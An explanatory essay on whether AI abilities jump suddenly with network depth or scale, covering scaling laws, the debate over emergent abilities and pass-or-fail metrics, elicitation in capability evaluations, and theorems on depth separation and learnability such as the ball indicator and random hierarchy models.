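# Do AI capabilities appear suddenly with depth or scale, and do simple tests miss them?

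## What it means for an ability to appear suddenly and for a test to miss it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which training sets from examples. Larger networks that train for longer on more data usually perform better. Some researchers hold that this improvement can be sudden, so that a network with a few more layers, or a language model ten times the size of its predecessor, may do something that smaller versions could not do at all. A related claim is that simple tests on the smaller versions would not have shown that the ability was coming. Either claim can be true without the other, since an ability may appear abruptly at a point that someone predicted correctly, or develop slowly while every test in use misses it.

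Developers who test for dangerous abilities at intervals have to assume they will get some warning between tests. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) state that Google DeepMind's approach relies on "approximate continuity". This means that general capability makes no large leaps while inputs such as computation and research effort rise gradually, so repeated testing can catch mistaken assumptions as systems improve. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how a dangerous ability can arrive before the next scheduled test if the gap between it and a precursor ability is smaller than expected.

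### Layers, training and loss

A layer is a row of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The network applies its layers one after another, so its depth, the number of layers, is also the number of times it can transform an input before producing an output. Width is the number of units in a layer. The weights and a few similar numbers are the network's parameters. For some functions, a modest increase in width can't make up for a missing layer, which theorists call depth separation.

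Training starts with random parameters and a measure of error called the loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, moves all of them a small step that way, and repeats. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes industrial-scale training as simple update rules that run for millions of steps over billions of parameters. The update rules contain nothing specific to arithmetic or programming. A model acquires such skills because they help it predict text, and AISI lists capability jumps among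 the phenomena that no concise theory yet explains in terms of these small updates.

The loss itself behaves very regularly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position). When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law:

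L(N) = (K/N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and K is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model is small or large. Similar laws held for data and computation. The authors saw no departure from these laws at the upper end, though they noted that the curves must eventually flatten. Depth mattered little. At nearly equal size, a network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, and only networks with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions were far from the trend.

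The loss can fall smoothly whether every individual ability appears suddenly or none does, because it is an average over everything in the text, and a rare skill contributes almost nothing to it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes a simple model in which a network learns separate skills one at a time, starting with the most common, and the remaining loss is roughly the sum of the frequencies of the skills it has not yet learned. With enough skills, the total loss falls along a smooth curve even though the network learns each skill all at once.

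### What counts as a jump

A jump here means a change in measured ability much larger than the changes before it, for a similar step in depth, scale or training time. Scale means parameters, data and computation taken together. Fast progress over calendar time is not in itself a jump. Shah and colleagues' continuity assumption, for example, allows very fast progress per month as long as each increase in inputs brings a moderate increase in capability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known candidates for jumps, abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

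In an invented experiment, networks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers trained on a puzzle solve 0%, 5%, 95% and 100% of the test items. The three doublings of depth add 5, 90 and 5 percentage points, so the second gain is a jump by the definition above. The two curves below both pass through these four results.

| Layers | Gradual curve | Abrupt curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 5% | 5% |
| 9 | 12% | 5% |
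| 10 | 26% | 5% |
| 11 | 44% | 5% |
| 12 | 62% | 95% |
| 13 | 77% | 95% |
| 14 | 86% | 95% |
| 15 | 92% | 95% |
| 16 | 95% | 95% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% |

On the gradual curve, each added layer brings at most 19 points, so a developer adding layers one by one would have had plenty of notice. The twelfth layer produces the entire gain on the abrupt curve. The original experiment is consistent with both curves because it has no results between 8 and 16 layers.

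A more elaborate statistic also fails to distinguish the two curves using only the four original points. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses an "emergence score" from earlier work on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. For a rising curve, the score is the gap between the best and worst results, divided by the square root of the median squared step between neighbouring results. On the four original points, it is 20 for both curves. When the extra networks are included, making eleven rows in all, the score drops to about 12 for the gradual curve and has no finite value for the abrupt one, because the median step is zero.

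Strictly speaking, performance can't follow a continuous curve over depth, since nobody can build a network with eleven and a half layers. Zhao makes the related point that, in theories with a sharp threshold, the jump may exist only in the limit of infinitely large models, while every finite model lies on a smooth curve whose rise gets narrower as size grows. It is then useful to know how wide the rise is and whether anyone has tested inside it. Real model families are often sampled more coarsely than the invented family. Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

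Too few test items cause a similar problem on the vertical axis. A model that can solve one problem in 200 will score exactly zero on a 100-item test about six times in ten, and so look incapable on a plot. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance. Results also depend on luck in training. According to AISI, runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, with some models memorising their examples and others generalising from them. An experimenter who trains only one network at each depth may therefore mistake luck for an effect of depth.

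### Depth, scale, training time and computation at test time

Zhao defines an ability as an average score, using a sequence of models, a distribution of tasks and a scoring rule. Changing any of the three changes the claim. Researchers report jumps along four kinds of model sequence, and much of the argument about suddenness comes from confusing them.

A clean depth experiment changes only the number of layers, or also shrinks the width to keep the parameter count constant. Extra layers let a model perform more operations in sequence before each output. Wei and colleagues suggest that the number of layers a task needs may grow in proportion to its number of sequential steps, which would make models fail sharply below some depth. Such a failure might barely change the average loss.

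The larger of two models in a language-model family usually has more layers, wider layers and more training computation, so a jump in ability between them does not show which of these produced it. Even "larger" can be ambiguous. Wei and colleagues point out that Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but used similar training computation.

To study how an ability changes over training time, the experimenter keeps the architecture fixed and tests checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved during training. If an ability appears late in such a run, the network had enough layers and parameters for it from the start, and gradient descent took that long to find the right values. The late appearance is evidence about learning, but it does not show that a smaller network would have lacked the ability or that a deeper one would have found it sooner.

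Extra computation at test time can raise a model's score without changing its parameters. The user lets a trained model write out a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the answer, or lets it try again. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time. Given a checker that recognises a correct answer, its score rises from 5% to about 92%.

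### A jump in ability, a jump in score, or a missed ability

Even if a score rises from 5% to 95% between two models, on many test items and over repeated training runs, the rise has three possible explanations, and each needs a different check.

One explanation is that the underlying ability jumped, because the larger model solves the task in a way that the smaller one does not. If so, a continuous metric, which registers partial progress, should jump in the same place as the pass rate. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on checkpoints of language models, using two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. It compared accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the right option and with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three began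 to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a threshold. This is evidence that pass-or-fail scoring is not the whole explanation for those exams. It does not prove that knowledge jumped, since a model's knowledge of a subject might improve before the model can connect it with the letter of the correct option. Zhao asks for stronger evidence, which is to identify a mechanism inside the network and show that removing it destroys the ability and restoring it brings the ability back.

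Another explanation is that the score jumped while the underlying ability improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that if a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting every token right in an answer of L tokens is roughly p^L. For a ten-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the pass rate from 0.1% to 11%, and raising it to 0.95 lifts the pass rate to 60%. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong tokens falls gradually, from 5 to 2 to 0.5. (The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue but close enough for the shape of the curve.) This explanation can be tested by scoring the same outputs for partial credit. If partial credit rises smoothly, there were measurable signs of progress before the jump. The jump would still matter to someone who needs the whole answer to be right,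 such as an engineer who needs ten correct digits.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Zhao gives the example of a test that mixes easy and hard items. If half the items are easy, and success on them falls from 60% to 40% while success on the hard half rises from 10% to 30%, the total stays at 35%. A later gain on both halves then looks sudden. Scoring the two halves separately would show the earlier changes.

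The smaller model may also have had the ability without the test bringing it out. Researchers can check this by testing the same model with different elicitation, meaning the effort spent on prompts, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning (a short round of further training). If a better prompt lifts the smaller model to the level of the larger one, the difference came from the test. Success after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, since fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal one. It is more convincing evidence that the ability was already there if the fine-tuning used a handful of examples rather than thousands. Failure to elicit an ability is weaker evidence than success, because an untried prompt might still work.

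More than one of these can be true of the same curve. For example, a model may learn the prerequisites of a skill gradually and then, as Zhao suggests, combine them into a new mechanism. A pass-or-fail benchmark may detect only that last stage.

### What makes an evaluation shallow

A shallow network is one with few layers. A shallow evaluation is a cheap test, and the word covers several economies:

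- The developer tests a smaller or less deep model and extrapolates to the one of interest. If the ability itself jumps somewhere above the size of the stand-in, even careful work on the stand-in may give no sign of it.
- The test uses few items, or one wording of the prompt. Rare successes then look like total failure, and a badly phrased request looks like inability.
- The scoring is pass or fail, which hides partial progress on any task with a long answer or many steps.
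- The model gets little computation at test time: one attempt, a short answer, no tools, or a basic harness, which is the software that manages a model's tools, memory and number of attempts.

The remedies differ greatly in how much effort and computation they need. Rescoring old outputs takes almost no effort if someone saved them, and writing more test items takes little. Serious elicitation requires skilled people and a lot of computation. When the problem is the stand-in model, the only sure remedy is to train the larger model, which the test was meant to avoid.

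## Two layers against three: what can be represented and what can be learned

Mathematicians can determine exactly whether a missing layer puts certain invented tasks out of a network's reach. They choose a function, work out how many units networks of different depths need to compute it, and show that the shallower networks need far too many. This result, called an approximation separation, covers every possible setting of the shallow network's parameters, which no experiment can do. But it doesn't involve training, so it leaves open whether gradient descent would find the right parameters in the deeper network. An optimisation-based separation also proves that gradient descent finds them, but theorists have found this kind of result much harder to obtain.

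In most of this work, a two-layer network has one layer of non-linear units (the hidden layer), followed by an output unit that takes a weighted sum of their results. A three-layer network has two hidden layers. Mathematicians have known since 1989 that a wide enough two-layer network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The separations between two and three layers are therefore about how wide the network must be. The width a two-layer network needs may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes the network too large to use in practice.

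### Functions that need depth

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, started from a tent-shaped function of one number between 0 and 1. It rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1/2, and then falls back to 0:

tent(z) = 2·ReLU(z) − 4·ReLU(z − 1/2)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and one tent takes two ReLU units. The tent gives z and 1 − z the same value, in effect folding the interval in half, so whatever the next layer does happens on both halves at once. Applying the tent to its own output produces two peaks, a third application produces four, and k applications produce a sawtooth with 2^k straight pieces. Each application adds one layer of two units.

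A network with a single hidden layer has no such shortcut, because its output is a weighted sum of units and each ReLU unit can add only one bend. A sawtooth with 1,024 pieces has 1,023 bends, so the network needs at least 1,023 units.

| Applications of the tent | Straight pieces | Units in the deep network | Minimum units in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 1,023 |
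| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 1,048,575 |

The shallow network can't closely approximate the sawtooth either. With ten applications, the sawtooth crosses the height 1/2 exactly 1,024 times, which divides the line into 1,025 stretches. A network with 250 units in one hidden layer can cross that height at most 251 times. Telgarsky's counting lemma implies that the network is on the wrong side of 1/2 throughout at least a quarter of those stretches.

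His main theorem extends the argument to networks with several layers, where the number of possible crossings grows polynomially with the number of units and exponentially with the number of layers. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate to an average error below 1/64. For k = 20, this compares a network of 16,008 layers and 24,012 units with networks of up to 20 layers and about a million units. Because the networks differ so much in depth, the theorem doesn't show the effect of adding one layer. An earlier, simpler version in Telgarsky (2015), *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, needed only 2k layers of two units each to outperform every shallow network whose number of units is less than exponential in k. Functions of this kind are also rare. Telgarsky's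 2016 paper shows that if enough points are labelled at random, deep networks of a given size, like shallow ones, usually get at least a quarter of them wrong.

The standard result on adding a single layer comes from Eldan and Shamir's *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015). They constructed a function of d inputs that depends only on the input's distance from the origin. A three-layer network can express it with a width that grows as a power of d, but a two-layer network needs a width exponential in d to bring its mean squared error down to a fixed constant.

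The first layer of the three-layer network approximates the square of each input. The sum of these squares gives the squared distance, and the next layer applies a function of one variable to that sum. In a two-layer network, each unit responds to the input along only one direction, and the output can only add these responses together. Eldan and Shamir use Fourier analysis to show that these directions cover a negligible part of a high-dimensional sphere unless there are exponentially many of them.

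Eldan and Shamir's function is a complicated pattern of thin shells. Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, replaced it with the ball indicator, which is 1 within a certain distance of the origin and 0 outside. The ball indicator is easy for three layers, since the second non-linear layer only has to compare the squared distance with a threshold. They proved it is hard for two layers by relating it to the earlier function. A sum of ball indicators of different radii can imitate the shells, so if compact two-layer networks could approximate every ball, they could also approximate the shells, which Eldan and Shamir had ruled out.

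The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes such results as "solid theoretical justification for the use of deep architectures". That is a fair description of what deep networks can represent, but it has a serious gap as an explanation of why they do well after training.

### Why a network may fail to learn what it can represent

Good parameters may exist, but gradient descent has no usable direction to follow if the slope of the loss at the random starting point is too close to zero. The sawtooth may be an example. After ten applications of the tent, its slope is 1,024, so a change of less than 0.001 in the input can take the output from 0 to 1. A randomly initialised network's output looks nothing like this, and almost any small change to its parameters improves the fit in some places and worsens it equally in others.

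Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, made this precise with fractals. Their simplest case is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n steps. Positive examples come from the remaining pieces and negative examples from the gaps. A network with 2n + 1 layers of 10 units can separate the two perfectly by folding the identical pieces on top of one another, much as the tent does. A network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units.

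The experimenter can choose which gaps supply the negative examples. If most come from the large gaps removed in the early rounds, a shallow network can get most answers right by learning the coarse outline. If all of them come from the last round, the coarse outline does not help separate positive from negative examples, and a shallow network of modest size does little better than guessing. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that in the second case the gradient of a randomly initialised network, deep or shallow, is zero with high probability once n is large enough, and the network's error is 1/2.

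This happens because the surviving pieces have a tiny total length after many rounds, (2/3)^n, so a unit is unlikely to switch on or off inside one of them. The network's output is then a straight line across each piece. Positive and negative examples within a piece have the same average position, so tilting or shifting the line does not help tell them apart. The theorem concerns the exact gradient over all possible data. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from small random samples, so it does move the weights, but the authors argue less formally that the loss is too flat for it to make progress.

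For a network with 100 layers of 10 units, and a failure probability of 95%, the theorem requires at least 35 rounds. A network of that size can represent the resulting pattern, which needs only 71 layers. But the last gaps in the pattern are about 2×10^−17 wide, finer than the spacing of ordinary 64-bit numbers over most of the interval, so nobody could write the target down as data in that format.

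Experiments in the same paper suggest that the problem begins much earlier. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks of various depths and widths on two-dimensional Cantor patterns with five rounds, using 50,000 training examples and a million steps. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks did better, and a wide enough five-layer network had almost no error. As more of the negative examples fell in the fine detail, the accuracy of the best five-layer network dropped sharply. For a triangular fractal, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

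*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of an earlier general conjecture that gradient methods cannot train a deep network to compute something that shallow networks cannot approximate at all. Its central idea is weak approximation, which means doing slightly but measurably better than a trivial guess. The paper uses a loss on which answering 0 everywhere scores exactly 1. A class of networks weakly approximates a sequence of targets, indexed by n, if its best loss is at most 1 − 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. With p(n) = n² and n = 30, the loss must be at most about 0.9989.

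They prove that if three-layer networks cannot weakly approximate the targets, gradient descent on a deep network barely reduces the loss, even after polynomially many steps and even if the deep network could represent the target perfectly. Each component of the gradient measures how well the target correlates with some function of the input that depends on the network's current parameters. Near a standard initialisation, these functions are smooth enough for three-layer networks to approximate. A target that correlates with no three-layer network therefore correlates with none of these functions, so every component of the gradient is tiny.

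The conditions matter a good deal:

- The inputs are uniformly distributed over a cube, and their number d stays fixed while n grows.
- The three-layer networks that have to fail may be extremely wide, wider than any polynomial in n. This makes the theorem apply to fewer targets.
- Training uses the exact gradient over the whole distribution. A version with added random noise also holds under further assumptions.
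- The deep network has polynomially many parameters, a standard random initialisation and a smooth non-linear function. The authors expect the result to hold for ReLU but did not prove it.

The theorem does not cover stochastic gradient descent. Other researchers had shown that networks trained on one example at a time can, in principle, imitate any efficient learning algorithm, so a hardness proof for that setting would have to rely on unproved assumptions of the kind used in cryptography.

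Malach and colleagues then apply the theorem to Telgarsky's sawtooth, the best-known demonstration of the power of depth. They use a version that outputs only +1 or −1. When the function has 2^100 segments, a network with ten layers of 100 units cannot get its loss below 0.9999. Three-layer networks fail too, so gradient descent cannot learn the function at any depth under the stated conditions.

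A shallow network may also fail to learn a function that it can represent. Parity is the product of a set of inputs that are each +1 or −1, so it changes sign when any one of them does. A two-layer network of modest size can compute it, but Malach and colleagues show that when the relevant inputs are unknown, no efficient algorithm can learn parity using only approximate averages over the data, as most learning algorithms in use do.

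If rules of this kind held for all gradient training, shallower networks would always show some trace of any learnable ability that needs depth. This possibility matters more for networks of many layers. But the 2021 theorem does not apply to the functions of Eldan and Shamir or the ball indicator, because two-layer networks seem able to approximate them weakly. These functions were therefore the natural place to look for one that only the deeper network could learn accurately.

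### Learning the ball indicator

Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, found one there. Their target is the ball indicator with a radius between 1 and 2. The shallow network has the usual two-layer form

N(x) = w₁σ(u₁·x + b₁) + … + w_rσ(u_r·x + b_r) + b₀

where x is the list of d inputs, r is the width, and σ can be practically any non-linear function. The deeper network is

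N(x) = clip[w₁erf(u₁·x + b₁) + … + w_r erf(u_r·x + b_r)]

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The clip replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. This last non-linear step is the only important difference. Safran and Lee put "depth 3" in quotation marks and concede that the network is not strictly a three-layer network, since no weights follow the clip.

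Their first theorem uses inputs from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which points very far from the origin are fairly common. The task is harder for a shallow network because it has to output nearly 0 at those points as well. For every sufficiently large d, there is a radius for which no algorithm can return a shallow network with a mean squared error below c/d⁴, where c is a fixed positive number, unless it runs for a time exponential in d. The limit comes from how well shallow networks can approximate the function, so neither more data nor knowing the exact radius would help. Gradient descent on the deeper network reaches any desired error with high probability, using a width, number of examples and number of steps that are all polynomial in d and in the reciprocal of the error.

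The paper's second theorem replaces the heavy-tailed inputs with bounded ones. Each input is the sum of two random points on the unit sphere, so it lies within distance 2 of the origin. For some radius, the shallow network trained by gradient descent has an error above 1/400 unless training runs for a very long time. The deeper network again learns the indicator to any accuracy. The lower bound for the shallow network applies to gradient descent with a stable step size, a smooth non-linear function and starting weights of reasonable size. It doesn't cover every algorithm, because a shallow network of moderate width might approximate the indicator well with exponentially large weights, which gradient descent cannot reach in a reasonable number of steps.

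To prove that the deeper network learns, Safran and Lee fix its hidden layer at random values and train only the output unit's weights. Each of the r hidden units is then a fixed random feature of the input, so learning reduces to training a single unit on these features.

They first show that suitable output weights exist close to the starting point. Setting the weights of selected features to zero changes the average of the rest, and with enough features this average can approximate almost any function of distance alone. Clipping this average gives exactly 0 or 1 for all but a small share of the examples. They then show that the random features are spread evenly enough for the gradient to point roughly towards these weights, even though the loss may have exponentially many poor local minima. Gradient descent therefore reaches a low loss on the training examples. Finally, they bound the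 difference between training loss and loss on new data, which extends the result to the whole distribution.

The resulting guarantee describes growth rates. It requires a width of at least 12,000⁴ (about 2×10^16) units and a number of examples that grows as the cube of the width. These constants were not optimized, so they don't indicate the size a real network would need.

### How large the proven gap is

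At d = 20, a squared error of order 1/d⁴ is 1/160,000 times an unknown constant c. If c were 1, a typical output could be off by as little as 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter comparing the two networks would probably notice no difference, let alone a jump. Safran and Lee say that a slightly larger error might be good enough for some practical uses, and that the factor 1/d⁴ comes from their method of proof. The proof combines on the order of d² shells, whose errors can add up. If the total error must be at least a constant, one ball must have a typical error of at least that constant divided by d², and squaring this gives the factor 1/d⁴.

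The second theorem gives a more substantial gap, because its error of 1/400 does not shrink as d grows. Still, a shallow network with that error would do a hundred times better than guessing 1/2 everywhere, which gives a mean squared error of 1/4. The time limit is also weaker than it first appears, because it is exponential only in the smaller of two quantities, roughly d and one over the square root of the target error. For any fixed target error and large d, the second is smaller, and the required time grows only as a power of d. Consistent with this, Safran and Lee note that a two-layer network of polynomial width can approximate the ball to any constant accuracy on a bounded region. The separation becomes exponential only when the required accuracy increases with the dimension.

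The result also depends on scoring the raw output. If the shallow network's output is rounded to 0 or 1, every misclassified point must have had a squared error of at least 1/4, so an average squared error of 1/400 means that at most 1% of points are misclassified. A two-layer network can do even better. On a bounded region it can approximate the squared distance from the origin, because that is a sum of one function per input. Comparing this number with the squared radius then correctly classifies all points except those very near the boundary. The comparison supplies the non-linear step that the network lacks. In this unusual case, pass-or-fail scoring would make the gap between the two depths disappear, while a continuous metric would reveal it.

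The theorem is still interesting because Safran and Lee show that a three-layer network can be trained to learn a function that two-layer networks can only approximate with a small but definite error. Before this, one could reasonably suspect that any function too hard for a shallow network to approximate would also be too hard to learn by training. The theorem also has some experimental support outside the conditions of the proof. Safran and Lee report that Safran and Shamir had trained both kinds of network on ball indicators, and that the three-layer networks did better even than two-layer networks with many more trainable weights.

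### Training both layers

Safran and Lee do not train their hidden layer, so their proof shows a benefit of the extra non-linear step but little about how several layers learn together. In *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023) study a similar problem but train both layers. Their target is ReLU(1 − ‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the distance of the input from the origin. Its graph is a cone with height 1 at the origin and a straight slope down to 0 at distance 1. Safran and two co-authors showed in 2019 that two-layer networks of polynomial width cannot approximate this function accurately for a certain heavy-tailed input distribution.

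The first part of the network averages many ReLU units to compute a single number, F(x). The second part receives only this number, applies another group of ReLU units to it, and averages the results. To fit the cone, F(x) has to be proportional to the distance, and the second part's output has to fall linearly to 0 at the right distance.

Tracking thousands of changing weights is usually hopeless, so Ren and colleagues first imagine infinitely many units. A layer is then a smooth distribution of weights rather than a list of them, an approach that theorists call mean-field analysis. If the first layer's weights point equally in all directions, their average response depends only on distance, and F(x) = α‖x‖ exactly, for some number α. The data are symmetric too, so training changes the length of all these weights equally and never turns them. The second layer's units stay close together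 and behave like one unit, with an average weight w and an average bias b. The whole network therefore reduces to

f(x) ≈ ReLU(wα‖x‖ + b)

Training has to bring wα to −1 and b to 1. A problem with a huge number of parameters has become one with three.

The proof is harder for a finite network. Finitely many random weights don't point equally in all directions, so F(x) begins slightly off, and under standard estimates this discrepancy could grow exponentially during a long training run. Ren and colleagues handle a short early stage with direct bounds. For the long later stage, they split the loss approximately into the loss the network would have if F(x) were exactly proportional to distance and a second part that measures how far F(x) is from that ideal. They show that reducing the first part does not noticeably increase the second, while the second pushes the first layer back towards the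 ideal. The discrepancy therefore stays small, and a polynomial number of units is enough to reach any desired error in polynomial time. In a simulation with 100 inputs, 512 first-layer units and 128 second-layer units, the network stayed close to the predicted shape throughout.

This adds an explanation of how the lower layer gets a useful training signal through the upper one, which an analysis with a frozen layer cannot give. But the proven disadvantage of two layers is even smaller than in Safran and Lee's first theorem. It applies only at errors of order 1/d⁶ or below, which at d = 20 is about 1 in 64 million before constants. The training method is also idealised. It changes the parameters continuously instead of in steps, uses the exact average over all data, and caps the size of the gradient because distant points would otherwise make it undefined.

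The first layer's task is also easy. Its weights initially point in all directions, so it computes something close to a multiple of the distance before training begins, and training mostly adjusts the scale. Ren and colleagues leave open the case where the target depends on distance within an unknown subspace, so that only some directions matter. The first layer would then have to learn those directions during training.

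## Proofs for networks of many layers

Comparing two-layer networks with three-layer networks gives little idea of what a tenth or fiftieth layer adds. To study deeper networks, theorists use hierarchical targets, which are functions that contain both simple parts and more complex parts built from them. A deep network can learn the simple parts in its lower layers and reuse them in higher ones. A shallow network has fewer layers to hold intermediate results, so it may need far more units or training examples.

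### The random hierarchy model

The random hierarchy model is an artificial grammar that produces a target of this kind. It starts from a label, one symbol from a small alphabet. A rule replaces the label with s symbols, other rules replace each of those with s symbols, and after L rounds the string has s^L symbols. Each symbol has m rules, and the generator picks one of them at random. No two symbols can produce the same block of s symbols, so anyone who knew the rules could work back from the string to the label. The network gets only finished strings with their labels, and has to predict the label of a new string.

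Cagnetta and co-authors, who introduced the model, conjectured that depth makes an enormous difference to this task. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, trace the conjecture to experiments and an informal argument. The required number of training examples would scale as m^L for a network with L layers and as m^(s^L) for a shallow one. With m = 4 and s = 2, the formulas give:

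| Levels (L) | Symbols in the string | Deep network, m^L | Shallow network, m^(s^L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | about 4.3 billion |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | about 1.8×10^19 |

The formulas leave out constants and smaller factors, so the table doesn't predict the results of a real experiment. But if the alphabet has four symbols, the last column also equals the number of possible strings. On that reading, a shallow network would do no better than a lookup table that has to be given every string once.

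The figure m^L comes from the number of examples needed to tell which blocks are synonyms. Two blocks are synonyms if the same symbol can produce both. Swapping one for the other never affects the label, so both give the same label probabilities. Blocks that are not synonyms usually give different probabilities, but at the bottom level the difference is only of order m^(−L/2), because each round of random choices weakens the link with the label. For m = 4 and L = 4, this is 1/16. A probability estimated from N examples has an error of about 1/√N, so detecting a difference of 1/16 takes about 256 examples, which is m^L, before allowing for the number of different blocks.

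### Learning one layer at a time

Ren, Dandi and colleagues turn this idea into a proof for the deep network. Each of their network's L layers cuts its input into blocks of size s and applies the same filter to every block. A fixed set of random sine and cosine functions first maps different blocks to nearly perpendicular directions, so the filter can treat them separately.

Training starts with the lowest layer, which learns to predict the label from the first block alone. Its output approximates the label probabilities for that block, so synonyms get nearly identical outputs, which can stand in for the hidden symbol one level up. The next layer does the same with a string s times shorter, and so on until one block remains and its output identifies the label. Each stage is an ordinary regression with a single best solution, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor one.

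The proven number of examples is m^L times a polynomial in m, s, L, the size of the alphabet and a few other quantities. The designer must know s in advance, and blocks that are not synonyms must remain distinguishable under the rules. Ren, Dandi and colleagues verify that randomly drawn rules meet the second requirement when m, s and the size of the alphabet grow slowly with the length of the string. They prove the conjecture only for deep networks. The figure for shallow networks still rests on the earlier experiments and informal argument, so the gap between deep and shallow networks remains unproven.

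They also give three informal conditions under which training one layer at a time should work. One is that the output must correlate with the lower-level parts of the target, so that the bottom layer can learn something before the layers above it are useful. A simple grammar breaks this condition. Its alphabet is + and −, where + turns into ++ or −−, and − turns into +− or −+. The product of each block equals the symbol that produced it, so the label is the product of the whole string, which is parity. A single low-level block carries no information about the label, because the rest of the string is equally likely to have either product. The bottom layer therefore has nothing to learn from, even though a network with L layers could easily represent the answer.

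Fitting the label must also not make the lower layers approximate higher-level parts of the target with the wrong features. Suppose the target is x² + 0.1x⁴, where x follows a standard normal distribution, and the bottom layer can compute only quadratics. The best-fitting quadratic is 1.6x² − 0.3 rather than x², because it absorbs part of the x⁴ term. With many inputs, such distortions can mix features in the wrong proportions, and every later layer then uses those incorrect features.

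Allen-Zhu and Li studied a family of hierarchical targets with this problem in 2023, and Ren, Dandi and colleagues cite it as a case where layer-by-layer training fails. The remedy, which Allen-Zhu and Li call backward feature correction, is to keep training the lower layers while the upper ones learn. Once an upper layer accounts for the higher-level term, the lower layer no longer has to approximate it, and its features improve. The proof relies on a highly specialised training algorithm. The difficulty doesn't arise in the random hierarchy model, because the label depends on the symbols below a block only through the block itself. It also largely disappears when the training data include the intermediate results, as written-out chains of thought do.

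Finally, fitting the label has to produce features that later layers can reuse, though these don't have to be the original symbols. In the random hierarchy model, label probabilities are enough because they are the same for synonyms and different for other blocks. Ren, Dandi and colleagues present the conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a target that fails one might still be learnable in another way.

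### Thresholds in the amount of data

Layer-by-layer learning can also produce jumps as the amount of data grows. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, studied targets whose d inputs follow independent normal distributions. Each target combines the inputs into d^ε linear features, where ε is between 0 and 1. It applies a polynomial of degree k to each feature, adds the results with random weights to get a number h, and computes the answer from h.

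A three-layer network trained one layer at a time needs about d^(1+ε) examples to find the linear features. It needs about d^(kε) to reconstruct h, if that is more than d^(1+ε), and hardly any more to fit the last step. Each layer reduces the dimension of the problem that the next layer has to solve.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, both formulas give a million examples for d = 10,000, ε = 1/2 and k = 3. Kernel methods, which keep their features fixed and train only the output weights, would need about 100 million examples for the quadratic part of this target and a trillion for the cubic part. Two-layer networks fall somewhere in between.

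In the limit of infinitely many inputs, accuracy in this theory rises sharply when the number of examples, written as a power of d, passes certain exponents. At d = 10,000, raising the exponent from 1.4 to 1.6 takes the number of examples from about 400,000 to 2.5 million. An experiment that increases its data by 20% at a time may therefore show a gradual rise in accuracy instead of a sudden one.

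The rigorous analysis focuses on three-layer networks. Dandi and colleagues also ran simulations that trained all three layers together in the standard way, and saw the same reduction in dimension. They also define deeper targets, but Ren, Dandi and colleagues describe the guarantee for those targets as partial and conditional.

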